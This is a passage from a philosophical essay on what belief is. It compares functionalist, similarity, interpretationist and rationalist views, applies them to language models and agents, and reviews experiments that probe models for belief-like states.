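Lewis's device can't deal with the last case, a community where everyone is mad. No state there typically plays the role of any belief, so no state counts as a belief on that basis. If the creatures are Martians with a different physical make-up, they don't share our neural states either. Lewis accepted that his theory couldn't attribute mental states to a solitary mad Martian. He also disliked making whether Karl is in pain depend on what happens in other people, but he saw no better option for a functionalist. Smithies and colleagues think it is better to stop defining mental states by their roles. In their view, we know from our own experience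 what conviction feels like, and we can imagine others having that feeling whatever its causes and effects.

The three steps depend on continuity. Actual patients already vary in how far their delusions connect with the rest of their thinking, and Smithies and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to set a limit on belief just beyond the worst human case. But a series of small changes can still add up to a difference in kind. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time becomes bald, even though no single hair makes the difference. Defenders of the constraint can say that states gradually stop being beliefs somewhere between the actual patients and the mad community, and that we should expect to be uncertain about the cases in between.

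The argument therefore depends largely on whether feeling convinced is enough for belief. Smithies and colleagues think it is, and that this explains why we take patients at their word. But patients who say what they think still have one sensible connection, between conviction and speech, which the argument's first step removes. Bergamaschi Ganapini adds in *Belief's Minimal Rationality* that a feeling of truth may not reliably indicate belief even in ordinary people. Someone can mistakenly think that she believes something, and a strong feeling might lead her to accept a claim for some purpose without believing it. Babies and animals also seem to believe things without any sense that those things are true.

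Mad belief is also harder to imagine than mad pain, because belief has content. If Ada's feelings of conviction had no sensible connection with clouds, forecasts, umbrellas or her own words, something else would have to make one of them a conviction that it will rain rather than snow. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the two convictions feel different, and that how a conviction feels may determine its content, perhaps together with its causal relations to the outside world. They leave developing such a theory for another occasion. In a mad community those causal relations may be too erratic to help, so the feeling would have to determine the content almost by itself.

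If mad belief is possible, functionalists can't use it against the rationalists. A community of the mad would have beliefs without the causal role of belief, so belief couldn't be defined by its causal role, whether or not the definition appealed to reason.

### A minimum that stubborn beliefs keep

Cherniak held that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that reason recommends. He also held that someone with certain beliefs and desires would do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that those beliefs and desires make appropriate. Students who get the Linda problem wrong still meet his condition easily, and so do most people with delusions, but the mad community doesn't.

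The word "some" leaves it unclear how much a believer has to do. If Ada expects rain and wants to stay dry, she could do dozens of sensible things, such as taking an umbrella or postponing her walk. A creature that did one of these and otherwise behaved at random might meet the condition by luck. To exclude it, Cherniak could require that the belief cause the action *because* the action is appropriate, but then he would need an account of "because" that doesn't mention reasons.

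Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks a belief can lack evidence, fail to guide action and be isolated from other beliefs. Her minimum requirement is that if the mind detects that the belief conflicts with another, or with what the person does, there will be discomfort and some attempt to remove the conflict. Lewis, for example, once noticed that he had believed both that a certain street and a railway were perpendicular and that they were parallel. One would expect him to change his mind about something as soon as he put the two beliefs together.

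Imagination isn't like this. Ada can imagine a wet picnic and then a dry one without being troubled by the conflict. Bergamaschi Ganapini applies the test to a man called Andrew, who seems persuaded that people who don't look one another in the eye when they clink glasses will have seven years of bad sex. He knows this is false, and knowing it doesn't bother him, so she concludes that he doesn't believe it. This seems right, and it gives functionalists a useful causal way to distinguish belief from other attitudes that present something as true.

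Trying to remove a conflict need not make anyone more reasonable. Bergamaschi Ganapini draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel tension when their attitudes conflict and try to reduce it. They may avoid unwelcome evidence, invent an explanation, or become more certain of what they already thought. In one experiment, children who were told they couldn't play with a toy came to like it less. The minimum is therefore compatible with beliefs that resist correction. The students in the false-feedback experiments seem to meet it, because the fuller explanation generally changed their opinions of themselves.

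This minimum is also fairly easy to state in causal terms. A functionalist can say that when two states with contradictory contents become active together, they tend to cause discomfort, which tends to cause a change in one of them. Loar handled contradictions in the same way. Researchers have reported signs of dissonance in monkeys and pigeons, which suggests that the reaction doesn't require being able to think about one's own beliefs. But this account only helps to say what makes a state a belief. To say which states conflict, the functionalist must already know which are about rain and which are about snow.

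People also don't always try to remove an inconsistency they notice. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes each statement in her book but writes in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. If she believes that at least one statement is false, her beliefs can't all be true. She may know this and feel no discomfort, and most people would think her sensible. Bergamaschi Ganapini could reply that conflicts between beliefs only *tend* to cause a reaction, and that this one is spread over hundreds of statements. But Lewis had to resolve his conflicting beliefs about the railway, while the author may leave hers alone. The obvious explanation is that she has good reason to accept both the statements and the preface.

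### Believers who think as we do

Stich and Levin replace the standard of reason with a comparison to ourselves. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, argues that when Cleo says "Ada believes that it will rain", she utters the words "it will rain" as if asserting them, and claims that Ada is in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind her own sincere assertion. This does not require either of them to reason well. Most people find Linda easier to picture as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller, so someone who mistakenly judges the first more likely is thinking as we do, and we can still understand them.

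On Stich's account, beliefs can be similar in three main ways. They can have similar causes and effects, belong to similar networks of other beliefs, or be expressed in words that refer to the same things. The situation determines which of these matters most. For instance, a girl called Alice can recite "E = mc²" but knows almost no physics. If quiz show producers want a question she can't answer, one of them may rightly object that she knows what E equals. If someone needs her to solve a physics problem, it is more natural to say that she doesn't believe that E = mc², since she has no idea what it means.

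Stich's most striking case is Mrs T, an elderly woman who is gradually losing her memory. She used to believe that President McKinley was assassinated. She still says so, but she has lost most of the other beliefs that gave the words their meaning. Stich thinks her belief gradually became less like ours, with no point at which it stopped being the same. He then imagines an experiment in which Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks and is told to press the red button if McKinley was assassinated and the green one if not. She rushes to the red button, and it is hard to avoid saying that she presses it because she believes that McKinley was assassinated.

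Like Harman and Block's view of meaning, this account doesn't separate the mediating states that belong in the definition from those that don't. Every connection can count towards similarity, and how much it counts depends on the situation. Stich wanted to describe the concept of belief that people use, and he thought there might be nothing that fits it. He didn't claim to give necessary and sufficient conditions for having a belief.

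Stich's view also explains why extreme irrationality is so puzzling. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer of southern Sudan believed that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices was an ox. To make sense of this report, we have to imagine ourselves sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox. We might imagine that we no longer notice obvious contradictions, or that we have very different beliefs that fit the claim. Either way, we are imagining someone so unlike us that our sentences no longer describe that person's beliefs well. Stich thinks our common-sense judgments about such cases contradict each other. We judge that a sufficiently mad person could believe that a cucumber is an ox, but also that we couldn't say what such a person believes. He mentions a patient who insisted both that he was Jesus Christ and that he was a heap of dung. Stich's account describes our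 uncertainty about severe delusions better than a firm yes or no would.

A definition based on similarity doesn't mention reason, but someone still has to choose how to weight the features being compared, as in any comparison between networks of beliefs. If the choice reflects the speaker's interests, it is a psychological fact about the speaker, and the definition stays free of norms. But then, as on Curry's view, two speakers could give opposite answers about Ada without either being wrong. Stich would need a standard other than their interests to say that one of them had compared the wrong features. Rationalists would propose judging the comparison by how well it makes sense of Ada.

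The visitors from another planet who reason better than we do are as much of a problem for Stich's similarity view as for psychofunctionalism. They are less like us than the students in the experiments are, so a simple version of the view implies that they are less clearly believers. Stich can reply that the visitors are similar enough to us in general, since they too perceive things, draw inferences and act on what they want. But if a creature differed from us just as much by reasoning worse, we would be more doubtful that it had beliefs, and similarity alone can't explain why.

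A similarity view makes it easier to ascribe beliefs to minds that reason less than ours do. Suppose Ada's dog Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks up at an oak tree. We naturally say he believes the squirrel is in the tree, but we hesitate when someone asks whether he knows that squirrels are animals, or could tell a real one from a squirrel-shaped machine that smelled right. On Stich's view, the ascription and the hesitation are each correct for the purposes that prompt them. Davidson held that only those who can interpret other people's speech have thoughts. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, points out that this has unwelcome consequences for human beings as well as for animals. Some people reach adulthood without mastering a language, and Davidson's view seems to imply that they have no thoughts. A similarity view lets us say that such a woman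 believes her lunch is ready when she goes to the table, while leaving open exactly how she thinks of lunch.

Stich thought that people whose beliefs we could never put into words might still have states that work like beliefs. He imagined changing our own beliefs one at a time until they matched theirs, and noted that our distant descendants may differ from us as much. They would still share with us an overall arrangement in which perception produces certain states, an inference mechanism produces more of them, and these combine with desires to guide action. This seems to define the attitude of belief functionally, without mentioning reason. But a mechanism that turned each state into another at random would fit the same description, and hardly anyone would say that a creature with such a mechanism was making inferences. Stich can exclude the random mechanism by saying that it works too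 differently from ours. The rationalist will say that it isn't inference because its transitions don't depend on what follows from what.

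## What each view requires of a machine

A language model is a program containing numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. When someone sends the model a message, the program uses the weights and the message to calculate more numbers, called activations, and uses these to choose the next word. It adds the word to the text and repeats the calculation. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so an earlier remark can affect a later reply only because it is still in the text.

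A language agent is a language model with a file for written notes and some tools, such as a calendar or a way of sending messages. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) takes its main example from work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2023 put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a short description of its job, friends and goals, and a file recorded in English what happened near it. The program used a language model to score the importance of each note, pick out the notes relevant to the situation, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went round town inviting the other residents and collecting their suggestions. Agents have become far more capable since then, but many still keep written notes.

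Suppose Ada uses an agent for her errands. On Monday she mentions that the shop shuts at six, and the program writes "the shop shuts at six" in the file. On Tuesday she asks the agent to make sure she doesn't run out of milk. The shop is a twenty-minute walk away, and at half past five the agent sends her a message telling her to leave. Does the agent believe that the shop shuts at six?

### Which system is the believer

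Nobody needs to ask which states are Ada's, so the boundary problem in her case is only about which of them belong in the definition of belief. For the agent, we first have to ask which states are its own, because the believer might be the model's weights, a single conversation, the model together with its file, or the character that seems to be writing to Ada.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's activations encode the attitudes active at a given moment, while its weights encode standing ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. This fits what a model learned in training, but the time Ada's shop shuts is recorded in the file, not in the weights. It affects the activations only when the program copies the sentence into the text the model is processing.

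A single set of weights may also serve thousands of people at once. One of them could be Ada's neighbour, who has told his own agent that the same shop shuts at eight. If the weights were the believer, they would hold both beliefs, but neither belief would ever influence the effects of the other.

There may be no single computer that runs a whole conversation and could be identified as the believer. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that a chatbot only gives the illusion of a companion who is there throughout. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his observation that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation, and one in Virginia the next. Only the transcript connects the steps. Birch compares this with a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment, where even detailed notes from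 one doctor to the next don't make them the same person.

Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are alike in a way that two doctors are not. If the second doctor had all of the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much more plausible that the patient was dealing with the same mind. They concede that this reply doesn't cover cases where a company sends easy questions to a smaller model. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's response to the same worry, which is that nobody denies an online shopping cart exists just because computers around the world take turns running it while it keeps its contents.

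In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware, a virtual copy of the model and the thread. The thread suits functionalists best, because a belief formed on Monday must be able to guide action on Tuesday. But Ada's requests on Monday and Tuesday may belong to separate conversations connected only by the file, so for a language agent the believer would have to include the file.

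A functionalist can't count everything that helps the sentence to have its effects as part of the believer, because that would include Ada, who reads the message and walks to the shop but isn't part of the agent. Causal connections extend past any boundary one might draw, so the functionalist needs a principle for deciding which causes are part of the believer.

### The notebook and the file

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed such a principle in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to the museum, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there before he looked, just as other people believe things they haven't yet recalled. "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays," they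 write, and nothing about that role requires the information to be inside the body.

"The Extended Mind" counts the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs because he always has it with him, can consult it without difficulty, automatically trusts what he finds there, and wrote each entry because he had accepted it. It doesn't count everything he can look up as a belief. The agent's file easily meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the model's output normally relies on whatever the program copies from the file. The fourth is harder to apply, since the program may have written the sentence simply because Ada typed it, with nothing that corresponds to accepting it.

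*Patrolling the mind's boundaries* argues that even Otto's notebook lacks an essential part of belief's causal role. When people learn something, their other beliefs usually change to fit. Waldo, whose memory is less impaired than Otto's, has written the museum's address in his notebook but remembers on his own that its café makes good coffee. When he hears that the museum has been demolished, he immediately stops believing that the café makes good coffee, but the address in his notebook stays the same. Otto might write the address on page 10 and the news of the demolition on page 20 without either entry affecting the other.

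Ada's agent can fail in the same way. Suppose she mentions on Wednesday that the shop has closed down, and the program adds this to the file without changing the earlier sentence. If it later copies only the earlier sentence into the model's text, Ada will get a message sending her to the closed shop. If it copies both, a capable model will usually produce a sensible reply. The information is therefore integrated in the model's text but not in the file, which is likely to contain more conflicts as it grows.

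*Patrolling the mind's boundaries* allows that a memory device plugged into someone's brain could hold her beliefs if it updated along with the rest of her memory, so the objection isn't about where information is stored. If an agent's program checked its old notes against each new one, those notes might count as beliefs too. Human memory is not perfectly integrated either. If people store beliefs in fragments, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, Otto's notebook differs from ordinary memory only in degree.

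This refines Clark and Chalmers's principle but brings back the boundary problem. The paper defines states as integrated when a change in some of them causes *appropriate* changes in others that are *relevantly* related, and it leaves both words for a future empirical theory of human reasoning to explain. Until we have such a theory, we can decide whether the file is part of the believer only by using our own sense of what ought to change when a shop closes down.

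### Functionalist verdicts on the stored sentence

Suppose that the believer, if there is one, is the model together with its file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that functionalism still doesn't settle whether that system has beliefs, because the answer depends on which causal role defines belief. The answer differs between versions of functionalism and views close to it.

Fodor's view most readily allows that a machine has beliefs. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, he held that a theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit common-sense generalisations about belief and desire. The sentence in the file is true or false, it helps cause the message at half past five, and anyone who knows that Ada needs milk could have predicted the message. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents satisfy the language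 of thought hypothesis, with English as their language of thought.

Fodor might have been less sure. His inner sentences don't depend on readers for their meaning, whereas English sentences get their meaning from how people use them. A sentence in Ada's diary is true or false and can cause her to go to the shop, but the diary believes nothing. To distinguish the agent from the diary, a follower of Fodor needs a suitable causal connection between the agent's symbols and actual shops. There is an indirect one, since shops caused people to write about them and the model was trained on what they wrote. Chalmers thinks that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, because they think literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have.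 But if the agent has beliefs and desires on other grounds, it may have intentions too, so their argument can't decide the matter unless they first show that those grounds fail.

On Fodor's view, believing that there is milk and wanting there to be milk involve the same sentence in different boxes. But according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the Smallville agents store everything in one file, where a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". A sentence like that in a belief box would be a belief about one's desires. The agent has a desire box only if the program and the model together process such sentences differently from the rest.

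For dispositionalists, the file hardly matters. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The message at half past five fits this, but so would an alarm that Ada had set herself. A system that believes the shop shuts at six should also respond appropriately in other situations. If Ada mentions that her brother finishes work next door to the shop at ten to six, it should suggest that he buy the milk. If she wants to leave a surprise on the shop's doorstep, it should suggest going after six. The alarm would still ring at half past five. On Stalnaker's view, an agent that dealt with enough cases like these would have the belief. Schwitzgebel's stereotype for belief also includes conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding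 the shop shut early, so on his view an agent with all the other dispositions but no experiences would be a borderline case.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it follows more or less directly from analytic functionalism that the agents have beliefs, because the designers built them to work as the platitudes say. But a design can fail, and calling part of a program "beliefs" doesn't give it the role of belief, so one would have to check that it plays that role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a way to check states inside a language model by testing whether a candidate state performs the functions of belief, of desire or of intention. If it performs exactly one of these sets of functions, it is a state of that kind.

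The test only works once someone has chosen a candidate. Chalmers faces a similar problem with his proposal for "thought logging", which would list all of an AI system's attitudes as they change. A system that believes the shop shuts at six arguably also believes that the shop shuts at six or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could follow the "or", so the list would never end. He suggests recording only the active attitudes, or the most significant ones on some scale. Whether an attitude is active is a causal question, but someone has to choose the scale of significance, and the obvious one measures how much the attitude bears on what the system is doing.

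Psychofunctionalists are the most likely to deny that a machine has beliefs. A note in a file doesn't fade as human memories do, and the machine feels no discomfort when two notes conflict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on this view language agents may have no beliefs, because they are built so differently from people. Chalmers, like Block, finds such a definition chauvinistic, and he doubts that the word "belief" is so narrow. If it is, he says, we can define "generalized" attitudes that AI systems share with us, and even a thermostat may have some. These attitudes would be enough for many engineers, who want to know what a system will do. But they are a broader kind of state than the psychofunctionalist's beliefs, so finding them in a machine doesn't show that the psychofunctionalist is wrong about belief.

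### A machine that looks everything up

Stalnaker's test concerns only what a system would do. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would pass any such test by looking up its responses. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* retells the example with spreadsheets. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer. Each spreadsheet on the computer has three columns. The first lists every possible state of the body's sense organs, the second gives a state of the muscles for each, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The computer finds the current state of the sense organs, puts the muscles in the state listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. A single sheet would always produce the same movement in response to the same stimulus, so the machine needs many sheets to behave as though it had learned anything.

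If someone had filled in the sheets correctly, the body would behave in every situation exactly as it would have with its own brain. By Stalnaker's formula, it would therefore have all the same beliefs. Most functionalists say it would have none, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. They conclude that a system's inner organisation matters as well as its behaviour.

It is harder to say why. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that the machine is static, because someone wrote all its responses in advance, whereas what people think today helps shape how they will respond tomorrow. Pelczar replies that the machine's later responses do depend on earlier events, because those events determine which sheet is open. He adds that writing the responses in advance can't matter in itself, because Ada would still have a mind if a demon had written down, before her birth, everything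 her brain might ever do. He concludes that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters for belief. He also argues that natural selection favoured thinking because of what it makes bodies do, but admits his opponents can say that thinking is how brains produce this behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

Lewis's method suggests a better reason, though Pelczar counts Lewis among those for whom inner wiring is irrelevant. The Ramsey sentence for Ada requires three states that act together, so that her expecting rain can combine with one desire today and another tomorrow. In the lookup machine, only the open sheet varies. If the machine is told that the shop shuts at six, it opens one sheet. If it is also told that Ada needs milk, it opens another, and the two sheets need not have anything in common. No part of the machine plays the role of the belief about the shop on both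 occasions. It is doubtful that we could supply one by grouping together all the sheets on which the machine would act as if the shop shut at six and calling being on any of them a state. These sheets have in common only the behaviour that the state is supposed to explain, so the state may not cause anything.

Nobody could build the machine, and the same is true of a much smaller one that only handled text. Suppose that a language model works with 50,000 different words and pieces of words. The number of possible texts twenty pieces long is

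50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model responds to texts far longer than this, and it has at most some trillions of weights, so it can't contain a separate answer for each text. It has to use the same weights to process many different texts. This removes the suspicion that language models are lookup tables, but it doesn't show that any of their reusable parts are beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly examine two things, whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act.

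### The character as believer

Interpretationists define belief by prediction, so they can look for the believer wherever prediction works best. Keeling and Street, citing Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's interpretationist work of 2025, argue that the believer is the character in a conversation with a language model. They claim only that the character plausibly has beliefs if Dennett's interpretationist view is right, and they don't claim to prove that view.

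The argument starts with a case in which characters have no minds of their own. Roberta and Callum are playing *Dungeons and Dragons*, she as a ruthless queen and he as a rambling bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, which he couldn't do from the state of Roberta's neurons. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her view of how the queen would act. This explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it still works when Roberta slips out of character and Callum stops the game to complain.

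Keeling and Street think there is no Roberta in a conversation with a language model. They argue that the model is not the player behind the character, because it has no unified psychology of its own. Several copies or sizes of model may contribute to one character, and a model's output outside conversations can be hard to interpret psychologically. The user isn't simply imagining the character either, as the castaway Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball called Wilson is his friend. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and they disagreed about what Wilson was thinking, nothing Wilson did could settle it. But two people who disagreed about Ada's agent could ask it when she should leave, and its answer would show that one of them was wrong.

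On this view, the character believes that the shop shuts at six if the most efficient way to predict what it will do includes attributing that belief to it. The beliefs belong to the pattern in the conversation and not to the machinery, so it doesn't matter that the sentence is in a file or that three data centres were involved.

But the *Dungeons and Dragons* case also suggests an objection. When the pretence breaks down, thinking about the queen no longer helps us predict what happens, and Keeling and Street count this against her having a mind. Characters in conversations with language models break down too. If Ada pastes in a strange enough text, or tells the agent to write as a pirate who hates shops, the helpful assistant may disappear, and predicting what comes next then requires knowing how language models work. Keeling and Street would probably say that the character is still the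 best guide to most of what happens, but the queen is a good guide to most of the game as well. Their distinction between the two cases therefore depends on their claim that there is no mind behind the language model's character. That claim still allows that neither the model nor the character has a mind, and that we predict the replies by treating the character as if it had one.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops a view of that kind. Mallory thinks that talking to a chatbot is a form of make-believe. On his view, its words are literally meaningless but have meaning within the pretence, and people can still learn about the world through it. Ada could then rely on the message about the shop as she relies on a thermometer. Interpretationists can reply that a pretence this dependable in so many unforeseen situations is hard to distinguish from the real pattern that Dennett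 takes belief to be.

Many people think that interpretationism makes belief too easy to have. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Chalmers avoids the complaint by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Whether it has the belief itself remains open. This lets people discuss what an agent will do without first agreeing about minds. Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a given state is a belief or only a quasi-belief. A convinced interpretationist would answer that there is no difference, because being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing. Anyone who thinks there is a difference needs a further requirement for belief, and rationalists offer one.

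### Commitments and reasons

For Brandom, the agent has a belief about the shop only if it can take on a commitment. It looks as if it does so when it sends a message such as "Leave now, the shop shuts at six". If Ada replies that the closing time posted on the door is seven, the agent will probably withdraw its claim and give a new time. If she then asks whether she could go at half past six, it will not go on treating both closing times as correct. The agent therefore comes much closer to meeting Brandom's requirement than the parrot that squawks "rain".

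But commitments also bind whoever makes them. Ada's promise to buy milk still binds her if she burns her diary, but if someone deletes the agent's file, nothing seems to remain that the agent could be held to. And if Ada finds the shop shut at five, she may blame the company that sells the agent, or herself for trusting it, but the agent has no reputation or standing to lose. A follower of Brandom could conclude that the agent only helps other people keep track of *their* commitments. Someone could reply that a community might start holding agents to what they write, perhaps by keeping public records of their mistakes. Whether the agent had beliefs would then depend partly on how people treated it, and Brandom would still have to explain what made this treatment correct.

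Other normativists require less. Wedgwood requires some disposition to reason well, which an agent that handles the cases of the brother and the doorstep seems to have. Zangwill requires only that norms apply to the agent's states. His difficulty about the stone is harder to resolve here, because a misprint in a timetable is also a mistake even though a timetable has no beliefs.

McDowell's view is the most demanding. A sheep that runs from a wolf has, in a sense, a reason to run, but McDowell distinguishes this from responding to a reason *as* a reason. Someone who can do that can step back from an inclination and ask whether what prompts it is a good enough reason to act. He thinks this ability comes with growing up into a language and a way of life. On this view, the agent would have to send its message because it saw that the shop's closing time was a reason for Ada to leave. It wouldn't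 be enough for "the shop shuts at six" to cause a message at a sensible time.

We can't deny this just because a mechanism produced the message. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own words too. He asks instead whether language models, like us, converse for a reason. Ada asks when the shop shuts because she wants to know and thinks the other person may be able to tell her. McDowell's followers can say that a model has no such reason for what it writes. Its training strengthened whatever produced text that people approved of, and the model would have written "the shop shuts at nine" just as readily if people had approved of that.

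Defenders of the agent have two replies. First, children also learn to talk by being corrected, as Sellars described, and nobody concludes that adults say only what once won approval. Second, current models can produce something that looks like stepping back. If Ada asks whether six is right for a public holiday, the model may go through the evidence in writing, note that she mentioned the time on an ordinary Monday, and suggest ringing the shop. The decision to send the message can depend on that text. McDowell's side can answer that writing out an assessment of reasons isn't the same as making one, and Chalmers notes evidence that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what produced its answer. But people are also sometimes wrong about why they did something, so this evidence helps McDowell only if the model's errors are of a different kind.

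McDowell can draw a sharper contrast between Ada and her agent. On his view, natural laws don't cover the events in which people freely respond to reasons. This can't be true of the agent, because its program and the computer's random numbers fix every step that leads to the message. If responding to reasons requires that kind of freedom, the agent has no beliefs, however well it reasons. But the same requirement could rule out Ada's beliefs too. If neuroscientists found that laws cover every event in her brain when she decides to leave for the shop, McDowell would have to say either that she had no reason for going or that something can respond to reasons even though laws cover everything in it. If he said the second, he could no longer use the program to show that the agent has no beliefs.

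## Experiments on belief in language models

Most views of belief require a thinker's states to fit the world, fit together and guide what it does, but don't require McDowell's kind of freedom. Researchers can test a language model for these three requirements. They have searched for an internal mark of truth, tried to predict a model's decisions from a single degree of belief, argued with models about the shape of the Earth, and trained false facts into models to see what else changed.

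### Four standards for a belief-like state

Cleo could find out whether Ada thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and change any number in a network, which nobody can do with Ada's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They look for an internal representation that sorts sentences into true and false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards that a candidate can meet to varying degrees.

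1. Accuracy. The mark should be right about most sentences on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
2. Coherence. A sentence and its negation should get opposite marks, two ways of saying the same thing should get the same mark, and the marks should extend to sentences joined by "and" or "or".
3. Uniformity. The mark should take the same form for sentences about cities as for sentences about plants.
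4. Use. What the model writes should depend on the mark in the way that actions depend on beliefs.

The accuracy requirement is a version of Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which is closer to Lewis's version, but they thought reasonableness was harder to test and explained less about why a model succeeds. Coherence is a rationality constraint, and use is the functionalist's requirement that beliefs guide action. Uniformity resembles Fodor's belief box, but its main purpose here is to let researchers read beliefs on subjects they haven't tested. A functionalist needn't require uniformity, since different states could play the same role in one system.

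Researchers usually look for the mark with a probe, a small program that receives some of a model's activations, but not the sentence that produced them, and outputs "true" or "false". Suppose a model had only two activations instead of many thousands. "Umbrellas keep rain off" might produce the pair (3, 1), and "Umbrellas attract rain" the pair (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for the true sentence and −2 for the false one, so it can label positive results "true". To find such a rule for a real model, researchers give the model sentences they know to be true or false and adjust the probe until most of its labels are right.

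A probe that succeeds on these sentences may be detecting something other than truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed very accurate, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Other confusions are harder to remove than missing negations. Researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and most of those are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties. Requiring coherence doesn't rule them out, because what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent too.

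Even if a probe detects truth, the model may not use the information the probe detects. The wear on Ada's umbrella carries information about how often it has rained, but she never consults it. Similarly, a model's activations can carry information that no later step of its calculation uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence that it was using that pattern of activations as a belief.

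In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler test of use by altering a model's activations while it judged whether statements were true. A general test is harder to design, because what a belief should change depends on the model's aims. A model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it writes different things. Behaviourists had the same difficulty with Ada's umbrella. Marks and Tegmark also found that the activations seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, which is weak evidence against uniformity. These probing results come from models that newer ones have long replaced, but the four standards don't depend on any particular model.

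### Predicting decisions from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models without looking inside them. They asked whether someone who inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers could predict its other answers. Each model received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and medical history. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two versions of a survey experiment would give the higher average result.

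For every case, three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of these stated a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Others offered a bet or stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.15. A bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease, and loses 1 point otherwise, is worth on average

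0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points,

so the model should accept it. If the prize is only 4 points, the bet is worth 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25, and the model should decline. In general, a prize of *r* points makes the bet worth taking when the probability is above 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). A prize of 9 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 10%, and a prize of 4 to one of 20%.

Smolin and Wilder wrote *z* for the model's degree of belief and assumed that it affects each decision according to the formula

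log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = α + β log(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*)),

where *P* is the probability that the model acts as if the answer were yes. They estimated α and β for each kind of decision from a separate set of cases. They required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action likelier. But the model didn't have to apply the threshold in the prompt. One that accepted the 9-point bet only when *z* was above 0.3 could fit the formula as well as one that accepted it above 0.1, provided it did so regularly.

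For the most capable models, this single number predicted most of what they did. Its predictions had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula in two domains and applied it in the third. The best models' own stated probabilities gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

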